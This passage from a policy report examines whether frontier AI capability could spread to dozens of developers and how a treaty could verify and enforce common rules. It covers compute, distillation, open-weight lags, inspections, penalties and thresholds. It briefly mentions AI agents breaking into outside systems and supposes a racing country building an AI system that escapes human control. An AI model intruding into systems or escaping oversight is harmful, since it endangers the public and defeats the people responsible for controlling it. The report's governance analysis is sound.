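| Grows 5x a year | Stays the same | 1.7 | About 6.5 |

In all of these cases, Belmark is still behind the frontier when it arrives. Better algorithms let it match an older frontier model sooner, but they do not change the ratio between the two laboratories, because both benefit. Belmark can match the leader's compute only if its supply grows faster than the leader's. To go from a hundredth of the leader's compute to parity in nine years, Belmark would have to increase its compute relative to the leader's by about two-thirds every year.

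A threefold gain in efficiency each year is near the middle of a wide range of estimates. Studies that Pilz and colleagues cite imply that image recognition algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2019, or 2.5 times a year over the decade to 2022. The estimate in Woodward and Rogoyski, that the required compute halves every eight months, is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year. The price of training one kind of image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold drop each year, though cheaper chips explain part of that. Across this range, Belmark would wait from three and a half to eight and a half years on a fixed budget. Most of these figures describe image recognition before 2023, so they are a weak guide to the large language models of 2026.

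Some followers have caught up much faster than this arithmetic predicts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, is 86 times higher. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and has almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, they would have taken about four years to close that 86-fold gap.

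Epoch marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have used its compute wastefully. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 and came out less than six months earlier, but took about 11 times as much compute, by another speculative estimate. If algorithms improve threefold a year, even that gap should have lasted more than two years. Either the estimates are far off, algorithms are improving much faster than that, or Moonshot had help beyond its own compute.

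More compute is unlikely to be the explanation. Epoch's estimates for the leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 range only from about 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations, while scores rose from 142 for one version of DeepSeek-R1 to 148 for Kimi K2.5. Both scores have wide margins of error, but the performance effect should produce a rise like this when the amount of compute is nearly fixed. The nearly flat compute is also a poor sign for parity, which requires followers' compute to grow faster than the leaders'.

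### Shortcuts for followers

One possible source of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese laboratories owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of the leading ones deny this. Distillation takes fewer resources than discovering everything independently, but it works only while developers can get answers from the stronger model. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against it.

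A distilled model may also miss abilities that its teacher rarely shows. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain a later Moonshot model's weak results on tests of cyberattack skills. This is plausible because safeguards on the public versions of the leading American models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves less to copy. A follower that matches the leader at office work may therefore not match it at everything else.

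Followers can also start from a published model. A developer first trains a base model, which takes most of the compute in a conventional training run, and then refines it in post-training. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as attributing every gain in GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, to post-training, since it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported an improvement of about 50 percent on its own coding test. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so in principle Belmark's engineers could have tried the same post-training. They would have needed Z.ai's skill, though, and they would not have had independent capacity under CFR's definition, because their next big advance would have depended on another company publishing a better base model.

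Know-how also moves with people. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues observed that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Leaks and independent rediscovery also spread know-how. A government whose spies stole a finished model could run it immediately, but the stolen parameters wouldn't give it the experience needed to train the next one.

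Staff who change jobs are more likely to spread know-how among firms in the leading countries than to countries like Belmark. According to *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026), about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, 32 percent for American ones, and the remaining 31 percent for organisations elsewhere. Another country might lure a few of its researchers home from China or the United States, but dozens of countries would struggle to assemble complete teams unless training advanced AI came to need far fewer people.

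### What keeps the lead with a few firms

The cost of building a frontier model has risen much faster than most governments could increase their research budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027 are right, the cost will have risen several hundredfold in seven years.

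Private investment in AI is very uneven across countries. Patterson reports that in 2024 it exceeded $109 billion in the United States, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures understate China's effort, because the state provides a lot of its funding. Money is also not enough for those trying to catch up if they cannot get chips. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases after the US government tightened its rules on renting out computing power in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware.

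AI that does AI research could widen the gap further. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that if training continues to need enormous resources and advanced models can rapidly improve themselves, the middle powers will never catch up. The assumption in the Belmark example that every laboratory learns the same improvements at once would then fail. Suppose the leader's automated researchers make its algorithms five times as efficient each year, while Belmark's algorithms become three times as efficient. Even if neither buys more chips, the leader's effective advantage grows from 100-fold to nearly 1,300-fold in five years.

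This argument holds only if the leader can keep its discoveries, and the tools that made them, to itself. If Belmark can download a model a few months later that is nearly as good at research, it can automate its own laboratory. It would still have far less compute for running automated researchers and testing their ideas, but its gap with the leader might level off instead of growing without limit. Nobody can tell yet which will happen, because it depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is experiments that need a lot of compute.

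### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag as the time between an open model and the first closed model to reach the same score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged three months for general capability. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months.

The newest figures, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), are from 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model on that date, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

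Government testers mostly find longer lags. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an even longer lag for a model CAISI tested in April.

The most detailed work is on cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on attacks against simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore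 puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A later estimate is at the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The tests differ, so this does not prove that the lag had started to grow again. But AISI had warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

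| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
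| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The choice of test accounts for some of the disagreement. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't do this with questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from third-party providers, whose versions may work less well than the originals.

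Judgements of a single model can diverge widely depending on the kind of work tested, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When it appeared in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in a comparison of web design and similar coding, which inspired the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week, the British and American testing centres had tried it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

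A lag in months can also make a large difference in ability look small, because when the frontier moves quickly, a follower only a few months behind can still lack abilities that matter. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60. Epoch AI likewise equates its four-month lag with eight points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

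The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind if distillation becomes harder while chips remain scarce. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag does not yet support this projection, but Moonshot may have trained that model before the new restrictions had much effect.

### Models that developers keep back

All these comparisons use models that testers can access, but developers do not offer their strongest abilities to everyone. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 November 2026. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted and to some business customers through a security product.

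OpenAI has similarly restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Even Z.ai, which is known for publishing its models, held back GLM-5.3 for a time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners had access to it.

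That restriction seems to have been brief, since Barry was treating GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which the model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. An open-weight developer can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until it publishes the weights.

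Restricted release affects who can use a model more directly than who can build one, but it also makes it harder to measure how far apart builders are. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If a leader had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of 93 days would mean an actual lag of about six months. During those three months, the leader could also use the model to help develop its next one, and no competitor could distil it.

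### When a few months' lag counts as spread

For somebody defending a hospital's computers, a lag of four to seven months means that frontier abilities are spreading widely and fast. Attackers can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor them. Such attacks may also be cheap. In AISI's tests, an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was less capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

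CFR's slider counts only builders, so it produces a different result for the same lag. Strictly speaking, even Moonshot would not count, because the frontier had advanced by the time it published. By that standard, frontier capability in late 2026 is concentrated, however many people run three-month-old models.

A strict reading is probably too harsh, but a looser one must state how far behind a builder may be. On Raschka's figures, Moonshot qualifies if the limit is 100 days, and Amazon does too if it is 180. But Moonshot is Chinese and Amazon is American, so the number of countries with a builder remains two. The French company Mistral might make it three. It published its Large 4 model in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* puts both near the top, though mainly on the basis of finance work.

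The world may already meet the lower threshold in CFR's questionnaire, five or more actors at or near the frontier, if each firm counts as an actor and "near" means within six months. It is nowhere near having dozens of independent builders. A sensible test would require an actor to train its own base model without another company's weights or outputs, and to stay within six months of the best closed models on private tests. Several of today's followers might fail this test, because outsiders don't know how much they relied on distillation, which means training on another model's outputs.

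Open models may even reduce the number of builders. If Belmark can download a free model that is a few months behind the frontier, its finance minister will find it hard to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a laboratory whose model would probably be worse.

### What would change the estimate

The most informative evidence for wider spread would be followers' training compute growing faster than the leaders' for several years. This could happen if investors cut funding for the leading firms while governments kept funding national laboratories. Such growth would be stronger evidence than another impressive open-weight release, whose quality might come from training on a leader's outputs. A shrinking lag on *private* tests would also be evidence, especially on long tasks such as the simulated network attacks, where followers have been weakest.

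A frontier-level base model from a third or fourth country would be even stronger evidence that the ability will spread, if its developer trained it on a modest budget and without distillation. So would signs that better models are no longer more useful for most valuable work, such as customers refusing to pay extra for them. In that case the leaders could keep improving, but dozens of laboratories might reach a level where the difference hardly mattered.

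The estimate should fall if the followers' lag on private tests passes nine months in 2027 and stays above that after their next major releases. That would suggest that they had kept up largely through distillation and rented chips. The estimate should also fall if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models. This would mainly reduce the number of people who can run strong models, but it would also deprive smaller laboratories of base models to learn from. Alibaba already offers its newest large model, Qwen4-Max, only as a paid service, according to TecAdmin.

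Evidence that AI is speeding up research at the leading firms more than at their competitors would point the same way. Outsiders cannot measure this directly, but they can watch whether leaders wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, and whether each release is further ahead of the open models than the last. One big jump would not be enough, because the open models' lag has widened and narrowed before.

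## Judging whether one set of rules could be enforced on many developers

If dozens of laboratories could train frontier models, a treaty would have to hold all of them to the same rules. Some kinds of enforcement get much harder as the number of laboratories grows, but those that work through chip factories and data centres hardly change. How much the number matters depends on what the rules regulate, whom they bind, how inspectors check compliance and what happens to violators.

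### Training, release or use

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, when it releases the model, or when other people use it. Training is the easiest stage to observe. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. He describes a regime that bans training runs above a set amount of computation, moves all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracks every new chip. If someone trained a dangerous model anyway, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. Inspectors would have many more training sites to cover with fifty developers than with three, but each site would still be a large building that uses a lot of electricity.

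Rules on release let developers train any model but require them to test each one before launch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tests that measure how far a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. The developer would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely.

Such tests take skilled staff and computing power, and the number of models is rising fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at $15 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the centre would have about $250,000 per model if it spent its whole budget on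 testing them.

A release rule also depends on the least careful developer. If forty-nine laboratories withhold models that can help design a pathogen and the fiftieth publishes one, anyone can get it. If each developer independently has a 99 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 97 percent with three developers and about 60 percent with fifty.

Rules on use have to cover hundreds of millions of people however many developers there are, but the number of developers affects how much help regulators get. Three companies that serve the whole market can watch for misuse and close accounts, and governments need to persuade only those three to do it well. If fifty companies were competing, some would see light supervision as a way to attract customers.

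### States, firms and suppliers

Treaties bind states, which then pass laws for the firms on their territory. As long as the leading developers are in two countries, their governments can do most of the regulating. Barnett expects coordination to become harder if development spreads, because a treaty would need the consent of more parties, and harder still if fewer countries align with the United States or China.

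One proposal would leave most of those countries out of the rule-making. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards for military AI and impose them on everyone else. They say cartels work best when the members are few and have similar interests and capabilities. A cartel of fifty developers would be large and prone to disagreement. The proposal also allows stricter conditions for outsiders than for members, so it would not produce the common rules that CFR's scenario requires.

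Rules can bind chip suppliers instead of developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, as of 2023, TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. The number of AI developers could rise from three to fifty with no new chip manufacturers.

The United States already uses this approach on its own authority. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If a data centre starts serving such a company after the chips arrive, it needs a new authorisation. The US government could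 therefore regulate the use of chips in dozens of countries by placing duties on the firms that sell and host them.

But enforcement through suppliers conflicts with the scenario, which needs builders that nobody can cut off at short notice. If a supplier can punish Belmark that way, Belmark is not independent, and the treaty needs some other penalty for builders that are. A supply cutoff that took effect slowly might allow both independence and enforcement. Belmark could finish its next model on chips it already owned, but it would fall behind within a few years if nobody sold it new ones.

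### What inspectors could establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer really did the computing it reported, and that the resulting models and data comply with the rules. They must also confirm that the developer did no unreported work on its declared chips, and that it has no undeclared chips. Inspectors who thoroughly examined Belmark's data centre might settle the first three points without learning whether Belmark had undeclared chips elsewhere.

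The methods researchers proposed between 2024 and 2026 each cover only part of this. The table draws on Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip production and ownership | How many chips the factories made and who received them | What the owners compute, and where chips sold before the register began are now |
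| Cameras and inspectors in data centres | That the declared chips are present and nobody has added, removed or altered any | What the chips are computing, and whether the country has other sites |
| Electricity metering | That a site is computing on a large scale | Whether it is training AI or, for example, simulating the climate |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | How many operations each chip performed and, in more advanced designs, what program it ran | Anything about chips without this feature |
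| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | That a secret project exists, if somebody reveals it | Whether such a project exists, if nobody does |

None of these methods shows that a model is safe. Inspectors might prove that Belmark used fewer operations than the treaty allows, but its model could still be dangerous if the limit was too high. Baker and colleagues treat choosing good technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem. They also limit their study to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checks on anything smaller would be more intrusive and need to be more precise.

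Current rules rely on much weaker evidence. Ansari found that the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing all lacked an independent technical way to check the computing figures that companies report. Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only if the data centre's operator cooperates. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detection based on power use alone.

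Ansari also rated 20 hardware methods by how close they are to working, and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. For example, he cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If work started at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, barely in time for CFR's target year of 2035.

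Even good technology would not help if governments refused to admit inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think governments would refuse, because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes, and checking it properly would expose algorithms, training data and military plans. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. In their scheme, inspectors would put their tests, and the developer its model, inside secured hardware that runs an agreed program and releases only the result, which could be just "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this kind with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break today's versions, so the scheme still needs engineering work that nobody has finished.

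*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, sets out a crude fallback until better methods exist. It provides for continuous on-site checks of how chips are used. If these checks cannot give enough assurance, the owners must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Barnett calls shutting down the chips a last resort because it also ends the profitable and harmless use of existing models.

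The number of parties also determines who can do the inspecting. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons directly. Three parties could do the same, since they form only three pairs. Fifty parties form 1,225 pairs, so they would almost certainly need a common inspectorate, and each party would have to trust it with secrets that the others want.

### Making a breach unprofitable

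Baker and colleagues list possible penalties for breaking an AI agreement, including sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared benefits or security guarantees, and, at the extreme, cyberattacks or military strikes. The other parties could also retaliate by breaking the agreement themselves. That threat might deter cheating among three developers, but carrying it out among fifty would end the agreement for the other forty-nine because one had cheated.

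A penalty deters a breach if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain. Suppose Belmark's government thinks that a secret training run would be worth $2 billion and that inspectors would have a 25 percent chance of discovering it. The penalty must then exceed $8 billion to deter the run. If Belmark also thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that other governments would impose the penalty, the penalty must exceed $16 billion.

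The penalty could be smaller if Belmark also lost its gain when caught. Belmark would then have a 75 percent chance of keeping $2 billion, worth $1.5 billion on average, and a penalty of just over $6 billion, certain to follow detection, would be enough to deter it. But a trained model is hard to confiscate. Barnett points out that training creates many copies and that the largest open-weight models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

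A secret run is less likely to be detected when there are more developers, unless the inspectorate grows too. Suppose the inspectorate can carry out 60 inspections a year, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing a secret run at the laboratory inspected.

| | 3 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of each developer per year | 20 | 1.2 on average |
| Chance of detecting a secret run within the year | 64 percent | 6 percent |
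| Penalty needed to deter a $2 billion gain | Over $3.1 billion | Over $33 billion |

The inspectorate could restore the 64 percent chance by making 1,000 inspections a year. Governments that feared frontier AI could afford this. Raising the penalty is less promising, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and many of the fifty might be worth far less than $33 billion. A treaty could instead penalize the state where the company is based, but that state may not have known about the breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that duties to report suspicious activity would help establish who was responsible, because a government or cloud provider that should have noticed a breach but did not report it may have been involved.

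The value of p depends on the weakest part of the inspection system. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting unreported work on declared chips but a 25 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational cheat builds a hidden data centre, and p is 25 percent. Better monitoring of declared chips would not raise it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend up to six largely independent layers of verification, each covering all four parts of the job. If six fully independent layers each had a 25 percent chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 82 percent. If the layers all tended to miss the same breaches, that chance could be as low as 25 percent.

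The gain from cheating matters as much as the penalty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, agreements can survive only if a cheater can neither keep its advantage secret for long nor make it decisive in that time. Having many builders could help, because a secret lead over forty-nine close competitors may not last. But each builder would also have forty-nine others to suspect. If Belmark believed several of them were already cheating, it might see a breach as a way to avoid falling behind, and its estimate of G would rise.

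Monitoring fifty developers would also produce more false alarms than monitoring three. If the system has a 4 percent chance of wrongly flagging each honest developer in a given year, it will raise about one false alarm every eight years with three developers and about two a year with fifty. Governments could learn to ignore warnings that are frequently wrong. Baker and colleagues propose responding to unclear evidence gradually, first by requesting an explanation, then through focused investigations, closer monitoring and temporary shutdowns. That should keep most false alarms from becoming crises, though it also gives a guilty developer more time.

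Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so if Belmark cheats, every other country may prefer to keep trading and let the rest impose sanctions. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI industries would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. This seems right for the great powers, but a small signatory that joined mainly for access to chips or markets may be less worried.

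### How a compute threshold loses its grip

Many proposals use a compute threshold to decide which developers the rules cover. A developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model takes on extra duties. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. A threshold saves regulators from examining every small model, but it becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient.

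If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, it will take C₀ / gᵗ operations after t years. The requirement for a capability that takes 10^26 operations now falls as follows.

| Years from now | Efficiency improves 3x a year | Efficiency improves 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

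A threshold of 10^25 operations would stop covering this capability after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. A threefold yearly improvement is near the middle of the estimates given earlier for the spread of AI, but Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, the capability would take less than 10^21 operations after three years, and a compute threshold would be useless for controlling it.

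Falling compute requirements could also make inspections less effective. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. A run of 10^26 operations lasting three months would need about 32,000 chips. Three years later, a run producing the same capability would need about 1,200 chips at the slower rate of progress or 150 at the faster one. The verification system that Baker and colleagues describe is designed for thousands of chips, so it might miss the later run in either case.

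The American rule on data centres would not cover the smaller run, even though the rule's limit is fairly low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have far more models to check. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 81 models will have used more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would roughly double the number covered. A few more reductions would extend the rules to universities and ordinary companies.

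However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators may be able to lower the threshold more slowly than efficiency rises, and would not have to lower it faster. A model becomes less dangerous if hospitals and power companies learn to withstand the attacks it makes possible, and regulators may then even be able to raise the threshold.

A compute threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. Ansari notes that developers can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it. Regulators would therefore have to test what models can do as well as count operations.

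Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. He thinks some restriction would be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview leading researchers regularly, because few people can now advance the frontier. But Inclusive Governance assumes dozens of frontier laboratories, each with a team of such people, so there would be more discoveries to control and more people to interview.

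Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. On that view, a threshold that works for two years has served its purpose if governments use that time well.

### Nuclear material, aircraft and banks

International Atomic Energy Agency inspections are the usual model for AI verification. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips come from a few complicated factories, and inspectors can count them. Ansari also takes a useful standard of proof from the agency. A chip need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later.

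But the same chips can train a better model every year, while a kilogram of plutonium doesn't become more powerful. A trained model can also be copied, unlike uranium. Vaynman and Volpe point out that nuclear facilities are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the country's conventional weapons. An inspector who examined a country's best AI might learn a great deal about both its industry and its defences.

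An AI treaty would also have to be stricter with the great powers than the nuclear regime is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections only voluntarily. Common rules on frontier AI would have to apply to the United States and China first.

Civil aviation is a better model for overseeing many developers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the International Civil Aviation Organization checks whether governments have adopted good safety rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. National authorities supervise the airlines. If there were fifty AI developers in thirty countries, an international body could audit the thirty national regulators, which would be easier than auditing every developer itself.

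Aviation also has an effective penalty, since states can refuse flights from places that do not meet the standards. Ho and colleagues suggest similar import bans on AI from uncertified countries. Such a ban suits Inclusive Governance unusually well because it does not depend on control of the chip supply. A laboratory can still train its next model, but the model is much less profitable.

The comparison with aviation fails where AI can do harm without anyone's permission to enter, as in a cyberattack, whereas an aircraft has to land at somebody's airport. It also fails for a laboratory that works only for its own country's army and so has no foreign sales to lose. Airlines have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and destroy their aircraft, while an AI developer's mistakes may mainly harm strangers. Regulators also know much better what makes an aircraft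 safe than what makes an AI model safe. Ho and colleagues warn that international standards usually take a long time to agree, and that models which were at the frontier a year ago are already outdated and widely available.

Anti-money-laundering rules cover even more parties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards and reviews whether countries follow them. Banks do most of the daily work by checking who their customers are and reporting suspicious payments. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the organisation adopt its standards because they think it serves their interests. The closest equivalents of banks in AI are cloud companies and data centres. The American rule of November 2026 already makes customer checks a condition of supplying them.

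This system could expand to fifty developers, or five thousand, because every new developer would still need a data centre. But it can fail often and still be worthwhile, just as stopping some payments does good even though criminals still launder money. That standard would be adequate for AI-assisted fraud, but not for a model that could help kill millions of people, because a single failure could be enough to cause those deaths.

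An enforceable regime for many developers would probably combine parts of all three. National regulators would supervise laboratories, an international body would audit the regulators, cloud companies would check their customers, and inspectors would visit only the few hundred largest data centres. These inspections are the least developed part and the only one designed to detect a government breaking its own rules.

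### Models that are already public

All of this applies to future models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and no treaty can recall them. Barnett considers it effectively impossible to stop people from running a published model that fits on a small, unmonitored cluster, and he expects most frontier models to fit. If the developer has shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities may be able to prevent further spread, but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

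Governments do not agree on whether to try to control model weights. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US rule of November 2026 removed an export control on the weights of advanced models. That control was part of an earlier regulation that the government never enforced.

The usual reply is that rules can still govern what people do with a model. Hacking a hospital is a crime whether or not the hacker used AI, and prosecutors don't need to know who trained the model. The number of developers makes little difference to such laws, but they work mainly by catching offenders afterwards, and many offenders are abroad. In the deterrence condition, p is low for cybercrime, and cheap AI increases the net gain by reducing what an attack costs.

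Regulators can control a large commercial service much more easily than somebody who runs the same model on a few machines in an office. A company that offers a published model to millions of customers needs a data centre, a bank account and usually a legal address, so regulators can require it to keep the model's safeguards in place and respond to complaints.

A government could make developers liable for serious harm done with models they publish, which could influence future releases but not undo past ones. Suppose publishing a model would bring a developer $100 million in extra business, and there is a 3 percent chance that someone suffers serious harm, traces it to the model and wins $2 billion in court. The expected cost is $60 million, which is less than the gain, so the developer publishes. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged more for dangerous releases, but they have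 little experience pricing this risk. Liability also requires a defendant who has money and is subject to the court, and with fifty developers it is more likely that at least one will lack the money or be out of reach.

Controls on dangerous materials can work without anyone finding the model or its user. A published model may explain how to make a pathogen or a nerve agent, but an attacker still needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences, and governments already restrict many of the chemicals used in weapons. These rules would be equally useful against attackers who never used an AI model. They would work best if every country with suppliers adopted them, so they are well suited to common rules.

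They do nothing about cyberattacks, which require only a computer and an internet connection. The best protection against these is time for defenders to repair their weaknesses. If the best open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, as the British testers found in 2026, a treaty could require leading developers to give hospitals, banks and software companies early use of each new model to find and fix those weaknesses. Developers of open-weight models would have to do the same, and wait a minimum period before publishing. That period would need to be long enough for a small hospital to install the repairs, which often takes much longer than writing them.

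## Judging whether governments would agree to common rules

Inspectors and penalties are useful only if governments agree to accept them. Each government will weigh what it gains by restraining its own developers against what it loses if others race ahead, and that balance depends on how many developers are building advanced AI. AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, which gave governments a reason to negotiate, but by December no agreement on frontier AI was binding, verified and near-universal.

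### When two rivals would both hold back

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table shows how much one country values each outcome, on an invented scale. In the first column of numbers, racing hurts only a rival that falls behind. In the other two, each country that races also endangers both countries, for example by building an AI system that escapes human control. The expected loss is the chance of such a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do to one country.

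| Outcome for one country | No shared danger | Expected loss of 1.5 for each racer | Expected loss of 3 for each racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, its rival restrains | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
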